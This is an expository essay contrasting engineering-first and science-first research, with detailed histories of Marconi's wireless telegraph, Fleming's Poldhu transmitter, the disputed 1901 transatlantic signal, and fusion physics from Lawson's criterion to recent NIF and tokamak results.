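# Engineering-first and science-first research: early radio, fusion, and how fast a technology can safely be developed

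## Two research styles, with the radio and fusion basics

Engineers have often made a technology work, and improved it for years, before anyone could explain why it worked. Can a technology keep advancing faster than people's understanding of it, and is it safe to let it? Builders who lack an explanation discover many faults only when something fails. When an early wireless set failed, its builder lost an afternoon's work, but a failed test of a drug, a bridge or a reactor can do much more harm.

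Radio from 1894 to 1925 and fusion energy from the 1950s to 2026 are good cases because each field contains both research styles. Guglielmo Marconi, who turned radio into a business, worked mostly by trial and error, while his scientific adviser, the physicist John Ambrose Fleming, preferred to calculate. Fusion researchers have switched between the two styles as a group. They rushed to build machines in the 1950s, retreated to theory in the 1960s and returned to building in the 1970s, according to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Washington think tank IFP.

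In engineering-first research, people build and test devices, and accept what works before they can explain it. In science-first research, they seek a tested explanation or prediction before they build at full scale. Most projects fall somewhere between the two. Thomas Edison, for example, combined trial with theory when he tried thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb. He knew from the physics of circuits that he wanted a material of high resistance, as Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* (2020) points out, which spared him a large part of the search.

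William Hammack and John Anderson describe the engineering-first style in *Working in the Penumbra of Understanding*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. An engineer starts from a goal and uses any rules of thumb that help reach it, even if the only justification for them is that they work. They use the mechanical engineer Billy Vaughn Koen's definition of engineering as seeking "the best change in a poorly understood situation within the available resources."

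People in this debate use "understanding" to mean at least three different things. One is know-how, the ability to make a device work repeatedly. Another is a fitted formula, an equation with constants chosen to match past measurements rather than derived from theory. The third is a mechanism, a causal account of why the device behaves as it does. A fitted formula is trustworthy within the range of the measurements behind it, while a correct mechanism also gives some basis for predicting what happens outside that range.

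A field can have know-how, a formula or a mechanism without the other two. The chemical engineer Frances Arnold, for example, developed know-how alone when she set out to make enzymes that would work in industrial solvents. An enzyme is a chain of roughly 500 amino acids of about 20 kinds, so there are about 20<sup>500</sup> possible chains, and no theory could predict which would work. Arnold took an enzyme that breaks down milk protein, changed an amino acid or two at random, tested the variants in solvent and kept the best. After ten rounds, in stronger and stronger solvent, the enzyme worked there almost as well as the original did in water. She won a Nobel Prize for the method in 2018, and said then that chemists still struggle to explain how the evolved enzymes work.

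The other two cases come from fusion. In the 1970s the builders of tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot fuel with magnetic fields, relied on formulas fitted to data, which they called scaling laws. Doubling a machine's radius, for instance, might make the fuel hold its heat four times as long. According to IFP, no one really knew why tokamaks did so well. A decade earlier the situation was nearly the reverse. Theorists could correctly predict some of the ways the hot fuel would become unstable, but they didn't know how to prevent them. The physicist Harold Furth recalled people calculating wonderful machines, and then "they turned them on and they didn't work worth a damn." His complaint also shows that a known mechanism can explain one kind of failure without explaining the whole machine.

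### The linear model and its exceptions

Much of the argument about the two styles is a reaction to what historians call the linear model of innovation, in which basic research comes first, applied research and development follow, and production comes last. People usually trace it to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. In *Science: The Endless Frontier*, his report to the president, Bush (1945) wrote that new products rest on "new principles and new conceptions," and that these come from basic research. By the early 1950s the new National Science Foundation was defending its budget with a stricter version, in which each stage depends on the one before.

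Bush probably doesn't deserve the credit for the linear model. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, found that the model's origin had never been documented, and traced its growth through three separate communities of scholars. Godin attributes its survival, after so many people had pronounced it dead, largely to official statistics. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, reads Bush as making two separate claims: that basic research sets the pace of technological improvement, and that practical aims, once mixed into research, drive out the pursuit of understanding. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that practical work is a fine place to do science.

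People have sometimes developed useful technologies before anyone could explain why they worked. Engineers built steam engines in the eighteenth century, and physicists created thermodynamics in the nineteenth, partly to explain them. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody explained how it works until 1971. The smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, long before anyone had shown that microbes cause disease.

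These cases refute the strict version of the model, in which application has to wait for theory. But they are all successes, so they can't show how often people who build without a theory fail, or whom they hurt on the way. The smallpox vaccine also shows the limits of working without a theory. For almost ninety years, no one managed to make a vaccine for another human disease, and the next successes came only with the germ theory. Physicians knew how to prevent smallpox but didn't understand the mechanism well enough to extend the method to other diseases. Works in Progress concludes that inventors can work around a small gap in scientific knowledge but not a large one.

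Some of the counterexamples also depend on what one counts as science. Hammack and Anderson cite the undersea telegraph, which engineers built while physicists were still puzzled that a current could move a magnetic needle. But scientists had discovered this effect, so the engineers were relying on a scientific discovery even though they had no explanation for it.

Radio, at least in its early stages, is one of the better cases for Bush's side. The economist Richard Nelson, quoted in Works in Progress, thought it most unlikely that mid-nineteenth-century scientists trying to improve long-distance communication would have arrived at the theory behind radio. That theory came from a physicist who wasn't trying to improve communication.

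### Radio: waves, sparks and detectors

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell worked out a mathematical theory of electricity and magnetism. It implied that whenever an electric current changes, a wave spreads outward through space at the speed of light. According to the theory, light is a wave of the same kind with a very short wavelength. Many physicists in continental Europe still held the older idea that electric forces act instantaneously across a distance, so physicists needed to test the speed of the waves.

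Wavelength is the distance from one crest of a wave to the next. A wave's speed is its wavelength multiplied by its frequency, the number of crests that pass each second. At the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, a frequency of 50 million cycles a second gives a wavelength of six metres, and a frequency of one million gives 300 metres.

Any electric spark gives off such waves, so people had made them, and even noticed them, without knowing what they were. The American physicist Joseph Henry detected the effect of a spark 30 feet away in 1842, two decades before Maxwell's theory. But Aitken remarks in *Syntony and Spark* (1976), a history of radio's origins, that observations like Henry's were not tests of anything. Heinrich Hertz, a German physicist at Karlsruhe, tested Maxwell's theory in 1887 and 1888.

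Hertz's transmitter consisted of two metal rods in a line with a small gap between them, connected to an induction coil, a device much like the ignition coil of a car. The coil raised the low voltage of a battery until a spark jumped the gap. To the eye this was a single spark. In fact the current surged back and forth along the rods many times before it died away, and each surge sent out a wave. The frequency of the surges depends on two properties of the circuit: its inductance L, which is its resistance to changes of current, and its capacitance C, its ability to store charge. The relation is

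frequency = 1 / (2π√(LC))

so that lowering either one makes the waves shorter. Hertz had begun with a Leyden jar, a glass jar lined with foil that stores charge, connected across the circuit. Removing it cut the capacitance and raised the frequency sharply.

Hertz's receiver was a loop of wire with a tiny gap, adjustable with a screw. If the loop had the same natural frequency as the transmitter, the passing wave built up a current in it, as well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing, and a faint spark crossed the gap. Engineers call this match resonance, and adjusting a circuit to achieve it is tuning.

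To measure the wavelength, Hertz hung a large metal sheet at the far end of a lecture room. Waves reflected from the sheet combined with the incoming waves to form a standing pattern, so the loop sparked strongly in some places and hardly at all in the dead spots between them. Neighbouring dead spots lie half a wavelength apart. Iron pillars left Hertz a usable space of only about 12 metres by 8, and he needed at least two dead spots inside it, preferably more. He therefore needed waves only a few metres long, since 300-metre waves would have put the dead spots 150 metres apart. Hertz multiplied the measured wavelength by a frequency he had calculated from the circuit and got a finite speed for the waves, which supported Maxwell.

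This is fairly pure science-first research, because the theory specified what to look for and which quantities to vary. In 1894 the British physicist Oliver Lodge listed what Maxwell's followers had expected of the waves before anyone had tested it, including that metals would reflect them and that they would bend round sharp edges. Even so, Aitken traces the work to luck. Hertz had been rummaging through the laboratory's teaching equipment when he noticed that a small discharge in one coil made a spark in another. He may have been toying idly at first, but he turned it into an experiment because he knew enough theory to recognize what he had found.

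Two features of this apparatus shaped the radio that followed. First, each burst from a spark transmitter dies away quickly, which spreads its energy over a band of frequencies and makes it hard for a receiver to pick out one station from another. Second, the detector, the part of the receiver that turns the wave into a usable signal, was weak. Hertz's detector was a spark so faint that he sometimes needed a lens to see it. This was enough for a lecture room, but a telegraph service needed a detector that would respond to a transmitter many miles away and drive a bell, a printer or a headphone. Maxwell's equations describe how waves travel, but they gave inventors very little guidance about what to use as a detector.

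### Fusion: heat, density and time

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. All nuclei carry positive charge, so they repel one another. A stronger, short-range attraction pulls two nuclei together only when they come extremely close. They must therefore collide at high speed, so the fuel must be very hot. At these temperatures the electrons separate from the nuclei, and the fuel becomes a plasma. Even fast nuclei usually bounce off each other, so the fuel must also be dense enough for frequent collisions, and something must hold it together long enough for a fair share of the nuclei to fuse.

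Nearly all designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse far more easily than any other fuel. Each reaction makes a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. The neutron flies out of the plasma, but the helium nucleus can stay and heat the remaining fuel.

In 1955 the British engineer J. D. Lawson worked out what a useful reactor would require. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains the reasoning. A hot plasma loses energy as X-rays, and below a certain temperature it loses more this way than the helium nuclei produced by fusion can supply, so it cannot sustain itself even in a perfect container. Both the loss and the heating grow with the square of the density, so this minimum temperature is the same at any density. Physicists measure it in thousands of electronvolts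 (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. For deuterium and tritium the minimum is 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees.

Real containers leak heat, and the rest of the argument is bookkeeping. Take a plasma with *n* nuclei per cubic metre at temperature *T*. Each cubic metre stores an energy of 3*nT*. The confinement time *τ* is the stored energy divided by the rate of loss, so heat leaks away at a rate of 3*nT*/*τ*. Gain, written *Q*, is the fusion power produced divided by the heating power delivered to the plasma. If the plasma is to stay at the same temperature, the outside heating and the helium nuclei must together replace the leak and the X-rays. Rearranging that balance gives the condition that appears in Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*:

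*nTτ* = 3*T*² / [(*f* + 1/*Q*)⟨*σv*⟩*ε*/4 − *C*√*T*]

The left side is the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time. On the right, *f* is the fraction of the energy that the helium carries (one fifth), ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, *ε* is the energy from one reaction, and *C*√*T* accounts for the X-rays. When *Q* is infinite, the plasma needs no outside heating, a state called ignition.

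Fusion researchers usually measure progress by the triple product, which is easy to misread. At a given temperature, a designer can make up for low density with longer confinement, or for short confinement with higher density, but temperature does not trade off in the same way. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, reached a triple product above 10<sup>21</sup> keV·s/m³, roughly what a tokamak at 20 keV would need for a gain of 1. But MagLIF's fuel was at only 2.6 keV, and Wurzel and Hsu warn that its result does not correspond to a gain of 1.

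There are two main ways to hold the fuel. In magnetic fusion, a magnetic field of the right shape steers the plasma's charged particles and keeps them off the walls. In a tokamak, coils around the vessel produce part of the field, and a current through the plasma produces the rest. The plasma is extremely thin, so magnetic machines depend on long confinement. The ST40 tokamak in Britain has held about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> nuclei per cubic metre, a few millionths of the number of molecules in the same volume of air.

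Laser fusion goes to the other extreme. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can until it fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule in the middle, and the recoil crushes the fuel. Only inertia holds the crushed fuel together, so it has to burn before it flies apart.

For laser machines, gain means fusion energy divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. NIF first exceeded a gain of 1 in December 2022, when it reached 1.5. On April 7, 2025, it produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. No tokamak has reached a gain of 1. The Joint European Torus, a large tokamak in England, reached 0.37 in 2023, though its operators were not trying for a record. In August 2026, NIF was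 still the only machine to have exceeded 1, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a statement from a company that expected to start up its own tokamak within months. These figures exclude the electricity that the machines draw from the grid. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical power plant would need a gain of about 20 for magnetic fusion and 100 for laser fusion.

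Lawson's balance gives the target but not a way to reach it. Predicting how well a given machine will confine its fuel is much harder, and knowing the basic physics has not been enough. In the early 1960s John Nuckolls, who proposed laser fusion at Livermore, estimated that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. The machine that finally succeeded used two million, as the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). In magnetic fusion, West German researchers discovered by accident in 1982 that a tokamak plasma, given enough heating, suddenly holds its energy much better. Tokamak crews learned to produce this condition and came to rely on it. They did not have a model that reliably predicts how much heating it takes until 2026, when physicists in Lausanne developed one, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old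 Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026).

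## How Marconi built a wireless telegraph by trial

In the summer of 1894 Guglielmo Marconi, who was twenty, read an obituary of Heinrich Hertz and decided to send telegraph messages with Hertz's waves. He had little formal training beyond private physics lessons and some university lectures in Bologna, though an old telegrapher had taught him how cable telegraphs worked. In December 1901 he picked up a signal in Newfoundland from his own station in Cornwall. He achieved this largely by changing one part of the apparatus at a time and keeping whatever worked better.

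Simons (1997), a former researcher at Marconi's company, writes in *Train Times, Irish Whiskey, Bad Weather, Potage and Poldhu* that Marconi left no detailed notes of his first steps. In *Wireless*, the historian Hong (2001) reconstructs those steps mostly from testimony Marconi gave some years later in an American patent case. Hong trusts the testimony because it matches what other people wrote about the receiver in 1896 and 1897. But Marconi was defending his patents when he testified, so the real path may have been messier.

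### The receiver

Hertz had detected waves with a spark far too faint to work a telegraph. Marconi used a coherer, a glass tube of loose metal filings between two metal plugs, with a battery connected across it. The filings ordinarily hardly conduct, but in 1890 the French physicist Édouard Branly found that a nearby spark made them conduct much better. Marconi said in 1902 that their resistance fell from nearly infinite to between 100 and 500 ohms (preserved by the Society of Wireless Pioneers, 1902). The filings keep conducting until someone taps the tube.

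A coherer is therefore a switch. The wave only has to close it, and the battery supplies the power to print a dot. But no one knew why the filings behaved this way. Oliver Lodge chose the name because he supposed that the waves made the metal particles stick together. The German physicist Ferdinand Braun recalled in *Electrical oscillations and wireless telegraphy* (1909) that in 1899 he was still asking whether a coherer acted as a resistance, a capacitance or both. Almost a century later, Simons wrote that the precise theory had "never been determined".

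Branly's version was also erratic. It sometimes responded thirty feet from the transmitter and sometimes failed at three or four. Marconi tried between 300 and 400 kinds of filings and settled on nickel with a little silver, in a small tube with the air pumped out. Simons gives the mixture as 95 percent nickel and the gap between the plugs as about 0.6 millimetres. He also repeats a story, which he calls apocryphal, about a new employee who filed metal for half an hour and produced a tiny heap. In the story, Marconi told him that this was enough for one coherer, and that only a worn, clogged file made particles small enough.

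Marconi's search was much like Frances Arnold's search for enzymes. He had no theory for predicting which filings would work, but each test was easy to run and had a clear result.

Marconi developed the rest of the receiver by fixing one fault after another. Someone had to tap the coherer after every signal, and tapping by hand was unreliable, so he built an electric tapper like the hammer of a doorbell. The current through the coherer was too weak to drive the tapper, so he added a relay, a sensitive switch that cable telegraphers already used to let a weak current turn on a stronger one. He also replaced his laboratory meter with a Morse inker, which telegraphers used to print dots and dashes. But the relay and the tapper created electrical disturbances that set off the coherer and made the printed marks too long. Hong describes how Marconi fixed this with shunts, high resistances connected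 across the parts that caused the disturbances.

Marconi could do all of this without Maxwell's equations, but only because he was working on a bench, where he could see a fault at once and try something else the same day.

### The earth connection

In August 1895 Marconi took the apparatus outdoors, where at first it worked over no more than 150 feet. He suspected that the rapid currents from the wave were leaking into the battery circuit. He added coils that blocked these currents but let the battery's steady current through, and the range rose to an eighth of a mile. He often had a specific guess like this about what was wrong, and he judged whether it was useful by the change in range.

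Next he enlarged the metal plates attached to the transmitter and receiver to six feet square, and reached half a mile. Then, in his most important change, he connected one side of the transmitter's spark gap to the ground and the other to a plate high in the air, and did the same with the two ends of the coherer. Signals now carried a mile, and eventually two, with hills in between.

Historians disagree about where Marconi got the idea of an earth connection. Hong traces it to cable telegraphy, in which the current returned through the earth and a "good earth" was essential. Marconi had been copying the cable telegraph part by part, so the earth connection was an obvious part to include. Geddes (1974), in *Guglielmo Marconi 1874-1937*, says he discovered it by accident when he set one slab of iron on the ground and held the other in the air. Hong's account better fits the wording of Marconi's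 1896 patent, *Improvements in Transmitting Electrical Impulses and Signals, and in Apparatus Therefor*, in which the signals travel "through the air, earth, or water," much as a telegrapher would have imagined.

Marconi did not derive the arrangement from wave theory on either account. He understood only later one of the main reasons it worked. The raised plate and the ground together have a large capacitance, which lengthens the wave. Over short distances, these long waves followed the surface of the ground and passed obstacles that would have stopped shorter waves.

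### Why better-informed physicists stopped short

Several physicists and engineers had much of the same equipment before Marconi did, and understood it better. Most of them thought of radio waves as a kind of light, as Maxwell's theory gave them good reason to do. The comparison was often useful, leading them to test whether the waves would reflect, refract and polarize. It also suggested a practical use. After a shipwreck in thick fog in 1891, A. P. Trotter, the editor of *The Electrician*, proposed that lightships signal to the shore with waves that fog could not stop. Captain Henry Jackson of the Royal Navy began his own experiments after reading about the optical work of the Indian physicist Jagadis Bose.

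Physicists who thought of wireless signalling as a kind of lighthouse pictured a beam that someone would interrupt with a screen, where a telegrapher would have pictured a key and a printer. They also preferred short waves. In 1883 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald had calculated that the energy a circuit radiates is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength, other things being equal, so halving the wavelength should give sixteen times the radiation. His calculation was for a closed loop of wire, but according to Hong, physicists often ignored the difference between a closed loop and an open circuit like Hertz's. They were again extrapolating, this time from a theory, and this steered them away from the large, raised conductors that Marconi found by trial.

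In 1894 Lodge used this reasoning and the sensitivity of his best detector to estimate that the waves might be detectable at half a mile. He called this "a rash statement not at present verified." He had little reason to check it, because he was using the coherer as a model of the human eye and sent signals between buildings to imitate very faint light. Three years later he wrote, in a passage Simons quotes, that "stupidly enough" he had used only "the feeblest power" and never tested how far the waves could go.

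Lodge later claimed that he had sent dots and dashes at a meeting in Oxford in August 1894, and Aitken accepted the claim. Hong found no mention of telegraphy in the reports of the time. Lodge had a "Morse instrument" on his table, but he was using its clockwork to tap the coherer. The best-known testimony in Lodge's favour, a 1937 lecture by Fleming, relied on what Lodge had told him by letter that summer. This evidence seems to refute Lodge's claim, although he had come very close to wireless telegraphy.

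Ernest Rutherford, then a student at Cambridge, fits the optical explanation less well. He used large plates, as Marconi did, and in February 1896 detected waves at a friend's house half a mile away. Theory didn't deter him, and he saw that the work could make money. But Lord Kelvin's estimate that a business would need £100,000 to start discouraged him, and he turned to the newly discovered X-rays, which he found more attractive.

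Jackson did want a telegraph. By August 1896 he could send Morse signals about 100 yards, the length of his ship, and he later reached a third of a mile. In April 1897 he managed two miles, after getting a more powerful coil and adopting Marconi's raised wires. Because he made both changes at about the same time, we can't tell from his results how much the wires contributed. The German physicist Adolf Slaby's results are a better indication. Slaby had been unable to get beyond 100 metres with apparatus copied from Marconi's. In May 1897 he watched Marconi's tests in England and saw the earth connection and the long vertical wires. That autumn he reached 21 kilometres.

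### Range and height

Marconi also measured how the range depended on the height of his poles, which he topped with 30-centimetre tin cubes at both ends. He quoted the results from his notes in a November 1896 letter to William Preece, the chief electrician of the British Post Office, and gave the same figures in his Nobel lecture, Marconi (1909), *Wireless telegraphic communication*.

| Height of poles | Range | Range divided by height squared |
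|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 30 m | 7.5 |
| 4 m | 100 m | 6.25 |
| 8 m | 400 m | 6.25 |

Each time he doubled the height, the range grew roughly fourfold. The last column is nearly constant, so a fair summary is

range = 6.25 × height²

with both in metres. This is a fitted formula in its simplest form, and it rests on three measurements.

Newfoundland is about 3,440 kilometres from Cornwall. Dividing 3,440,000 metres by 6.25 and taking the square root gives a mast about 740 metres high, more than twice the height of the Eiffel Tower. This figure is uncertain because the distance is 8,600 times the longest range in the table. The first and last measurements alone fit an exponent of about 1.87 instead of 2, which would raise the mast to about 1,020 metres.

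The formula also leaves out almost everything except height. When Marconi put cubes one metre on a side on the same 8-metre poles, the range rose from 400 metres to 2,400. If the constant is adjusted to fit that result, the mast needed to cross the Atlantic falls to about 300 metres. The original formula predicts a range of about 560 kilometres for Slaby's 300-metre wires, hung from balloons, but their actual range was 21 kilometres. It can also predict too short a range. In January 1901 Marconi sent signals 186 miles, or 300 kilometres, along the English coast. *Marconi System of Wireless Telegraphy*, a newspaper report of a lecture by Fleming, gives the mast's height as 160 feet, for which the formula predicts about 15 kilometres.

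These installations also differed in power, wires, detectors and the ground beneath them, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of height. A designer in 1901 faced the same problem. Marconi could predict from the formula that raising the aerial would help, but it was little help in deciding how high to raise it for a new station.

Some people at the company took the rule literally. In 1899 its chief electrician told a magazine that with a second Eiffel Tower in New York, one could signal to Paris. Marconi found very tall wires too expensive, so he used more wires instead, which raised the capacitance, and increased the power. Scientific American (1902) noted after the Atlantic test that he had not kept the old ratio of mast height to distance. Judging from the reports, its writer thought the masts in Cornwall were no taller than those commonly used for 50 or 60 miles. By Marconi's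 account, they were only 48 metres high.

### Two routes to a better transmitter

Increasing the transmitter's power was difficult. In Marconi's early transmitters, the spark gap was part of the aerial. In 1898, Braun wondered why the range had stalled at around 15 kilometres when experimenters could raise the voltage and use a longer spark.

Braun found his answer in published measurements. Another physicist had found that each swing of the current was roughly a quarter weaker than the one before with a tiny spark gap, and about a third weaker with a gap of five millimetres. Braun concluded that a longer spark used up much of the extra energy. Physicists also knew that the current kept swinging for much longer when a large capacitor discharged through a closed circuit. One had photographed up to twenty half-swings in 1862. So Braun moved the spark from the aerial to a separate circuit with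 a large capacitor, which could then feed energy to the aerial through a pair of coils. When he tried this, it worked better over a distance.

Marconi patented a similar arrangement in 1900. He called his pair of coils a "jigger" and had learned by trial how to shape and wind it. According to Marconi, he and Braun did part of this work at the same time without knowing of each other.

Braun thus used theory to diagnose a fault that was hard to see, since a spark that wastes energy looks much like one that doesn't. He reasoned from known facts to a better transmitter, but he still had to test it to find out whether he had overlooked something.

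### Marconi and Fleming at Poldhu

The company's directors agreed to the Atlantic experiment in July 1900, and the company chose a site at Poldhu in Cornwall. Marconi put his adviser Fleming, who had studied under Maxwell and had long experience with electric power stations, in charge of the power plant. Marconi's usual induction coil supplied only 100 to 200 watts and had not reached 200 miles. Since the intensity of the waves falls with the square of the distance, crossing the Atlantic would take 100 to 400 times as much energy. Fleming planned a station with an engine and a generator, about 25 kilowatts in all.

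Marconi had asked for a spark two inches long, which required well over 100,000 volts. No single transformer could supply that, so Fleming raised the voltage in two stages. A generator and transformer charged a large capacitor to 20,000 volts. That capacitor discharged through a spark gap, and a second transformer raised the voltage of the discharge to charge a smaller capacitor. The smaller capacitor discharged through a second gap and produced the rapid currents that went to the aerial.

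Fleming tested the scheme in his London laboratory for months before taking it to Cornwall, recording voltages, currents, frequencies and spark lengths as he went. In April 1901 he found that holding down the key for a dash produced a continuous arc instead of separate sparks. He traced the problem to a mismatch in timing between the current and the voltage, added inductance to correct it, and got a second spark of 41 millimetres. He still made some of his discoveries by trial. He had assumed that the generator voltage should be as high as possible, between 1,400 and 2,000 volts, but in May he wrote that "the true secret of success" was to use about 400.

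On July 4, 1901, Fleming and Marconi first tested the plant over a long distance, using two of the new masts to send to a station at Crookhaven in Ireland. No record of the result survives. Hong infers that the test failed, partly because Fleming never claimed success and the two men started altering the equipment straight afterwards. This evidence is indirect but fairly convincing.

The fault was probably in the tuning. For two circuits to be in tune, the product of inductance and capacitance must be the same in both. Fleming knew this, but he could not calculate the inductance of the transformer he had designed, and engineers had no instrument for measuring wavelength directly. One came out of tests that Braun started the following year.

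On July 8 Fleming measured the currents and concluded that the aerial was out of tune with the circuit feeding it. Marconi proposed a different remedy, replacing Fleming's transformer with one of his own, a "jigger" whose behaviour he knew from long practice. Two days later they had, in Fleming's words, "some good experiments." By autumn Marconi was sending signals 225 miles to Crookhaven "without the least difficulty," as he later recalled.

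Marconi, a practical man, also depended on Fleming the theorist. He had no experience of building a power station, and without Fleming's he would have had little to tune. Marconi was partly responsible for the trouble, because Fleming had adopted the awkward two-stage design to meet Marconi's figure of two inches. The company soon replaced it with a single stage. The system still had trouble sending dashes without an arc, so the Atlantic test used only dots.

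Marconi's confidence in his own judgment cost the company more with the aerial. He designed a ring of twenty masts, each 200 feet high, holding up a cone of wires. Richard Vyvyan, one of the company's engineers, doubted that it would stand. The company built it at Poldhu anyway, and put up another like it in Massachusetts. A storm brought down the Poldhu aerial on September 17, 1901, and the American one fell soon after. Marconi was still working by trial, but each trial now meant paying for a construction project, whereas six years earlier a failed aerial had meant losing a tin cube and a few metres of pole.

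### Was radio science-first after all?

One objection to calling this work engineering-first is that the science had already been done, since Maxwell had predicted the waves Marconi used and Hertz had found them. Lodge (1900), in *Signalling across space without wires*, recalled that even before Hertz's experiments, Maxwell's followers could calculate the length of the waves and knew how to produce any length from a foot to a thousand miles. Marconi started with this knowledge, Hertz's transmitter and Branly's tube.

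Preece's career strengthens the objection, because if practical experience of telegraphy had been enough to invent radio, he should have been well placed to do it. He was the best-known telegraph engineer in Britain and had spent years trying to signal to lightships without wires, both by sending currents through the earth and by using the magnetic effect of one wire on another. But according to Hong, he never thought of using Hertz's waves until he met Marconi.

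The objection is right about the waves but much less convincing about the telegraph. Maxwell's theory didn't specify which filings to put in a coherer, or predict that a spark in the tapper would print a false dash. FitzGerald's formula, applied outside its proper range, suggested changing the wavelength in the wrong direction, and Marconi passed Lodge's estimated distance limit within weeks of going outdoors. Science gave Marconi a good place to start looking, as circuit theory had done for Edison. But he found most of what made the telegraph work by trial, and he used some of it for years before anyone could explain it. In his Nobel lecture of 1909, he said that many facts about sending waves over great distances "still await a satisfactory explanation."

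## Long-distance radio before its explanation, 1901 to 1925

On 12 December 1901 Marconi and his assistant George Kemp listened for signals from the Poldhu station in Cornwall at an abandoned military hospital near St John's, Newfoundland. A kite held up their aerial, a 152-metre wire. The Poldhu operators sent the letter S, three dots, repeatedly for several hours. Marconi wrote in his notebook that he had picked up signals at 12:30, 1:10 and 2:20. The notebook is the only surviving evidence, according to the Canadian radio scientist Belrose (1995), who does not believe that Marconi heard the signals.

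People had reasons for doubt from the start. Marconi had brought a tuned receiver but went back to an older, untuned one because the tuned one was hard to adjust while the kite bobbed about. He listened through a telephone earpiece instead of printing the dots on tape. *December 1901*, from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, reports that some critics objected that he knew which letter to expect and when. The transmitter may have sparked only two or three times a second. At that rate, Belrose argues, each dot would have been a single click, which Marconi could not have told apart from atmospheric noise.

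The claim became less plausible once physicists understood the upper atmosphere. Belrose puts Poldhu's wavelength at about 350 metres, and the whole path lay in daylight, when the atmosphere heavily absorbs such waves. Ratcliffe (1974), in *Scientists' reactions to Marconi's transatlantic radio experiment*, listed the conditions under which Marconi could have received the signal. All of them required a receiver much more sensitive than the one he used on a ship two months later.

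Marconi's defenders tested the path from Poldhu to Newfoundland in the winter of 2006–07, when the sun was about as quiet as it had been in 1901. Lee, Craig and Matthew (2008), in *The Marconi Beacon Experiment of 2006-07*, report that a station in Newfoundland picked up a 100-watt beacon at Poldhu in full daylight. This shows that a signal can cross by day, but not that a crude receiver could have detected it. The beacon's wavelength was 153 metres, less than half of Poldhu's in 1901, and a computer extracted its signal from the noise with a filter less than one cycle per second wide. The experiment therefore doesn't justify their conclusion that the question is now how Marconi succeeded rather than whether he did.

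Marconi produced much better evidence in February 1902. On the liner *Philadelphia*, his receiver printed messages from Poldhu at distances up to 1,551 miles and signals up to 2,099 miles, and the captain signed the tape. McClure (1902), in *Messages to Mid-Ocean*, explained why the tape mattered: "so long as a man stands between, we doubt." Unexpectedly, the longest ranges came at night, and by day the signals could not be received beyond about 700 miles. Marconi still told McClure that range "depends merely on the height of wire used and the amount of power," and that he could work out what it would take to reach Australia.

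### Bending or reflection

Even the ranges on the *Philadelphia* were hard to explain, because radio waves, like light, travel in nearly straight lines, and the curve of the Earth should have blocked them from reaching distant ships. Marconi said in his Nobel lecture that the two stations in his 186-mile test of January 1901 would have had to be more than 1,600 metres high to clear the curve, and neither was above 100 metres. By the same calculation, masts in Cornwall and Newfoundland would each have to be about 240 kilometres high.

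One possible explanation was diffraction, the bending of waves into the shadow behind an obstacle. Waves bend more when they are longer compared with the obstacle, which is why sound bends round a house much more than light does. Radio waves are far longer than light waves, so perhaps they bent far enough around the Earth. The physicist Lord Rayleigh wrote in 1903 that Marconi's success suggested "a more decided bending or diffraction" than had been expected. That year the Cambridge mathematician Hector Macdonald published a diffraction theory in which the Earth was a perfectly conducting sphere surrounded by empty space.

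According to Ratcliffe, simple physical arguments showed that the early explanations were mistaken. Comparing sizes is enough to raise doubt. The Earth's radius is about 18,000 times Poldhu's wavelength. A marble 18 millimetres across casts a sharp shadow in visible light, and its radius is about the same multiple of the light's wavelength.

Henri Poincaré in France and John Nicholson in England carried the calculation further, and mathematicians calculated that the field should die away exponentially beyond the horizon. In Munich, Arnold Sommerfeld studied how the conductivity of the ground affects the waves. Marconi thought conductivity was the important factor. In 1902 he had noticed that signals between a ship and the shore at Poole weakened whenever a spit of sand about a kilometre wide lay between them, and he came to believe that the waves glided along the conducting surface of the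 sea. Love (1915), in *The transmission of electric waves over the surface of the Earth*, called the theorists' results "somewhat discordant."

Arthur Kennelly in the United States and Oliver Heaviside in England had independently proposed a different explanation in 1902. If a layer high in the atmosphere conducted electricity, it would reflect radio waves as Hertz's metal sheet had, and the waves could travel round the Earth by bouncing between the layer and the sea. They were right, but Ratcliffe writes that they believed the upper air to be highly conducting only because its pressure was low. About ten years later the English engineer William Eccles suggested a better reason, which was that sunlight breaks up the air into ions and free electrons. Still, nobody had shown directly that the layer existed.

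### A service without an explanation

Marconi exchanged his first official messages across the Atlantic in December 1902. In the spring of 1903, *The Times* of London briefly printed wireless news from its New York correspondent, until the insulation failed at Marconi's Canadian station, Glace Bay. From June 1904, some Cunard liners received news every day of the crossing, according to Marconi's account in History Weblog's *First radio transmissions across the Atlantic* (2011). In October 1907, he opened a commercial service between Glace Bay and Clifden in Ireland.

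It is hard to tell how well the service worked. Marconi said it ran for nearly two years without serious interruption, until a fire at Glace Bay. Belrose thinks Marconi was still struggling to make it reliable in 1908, and quotes American enthusiasts who said a rival's station had picked up messages that Marconi's own stations couldn't exchange. Marconi was selling the service and the enthusiasts were defending amateur radio before the Senate, so neither account is impartial.

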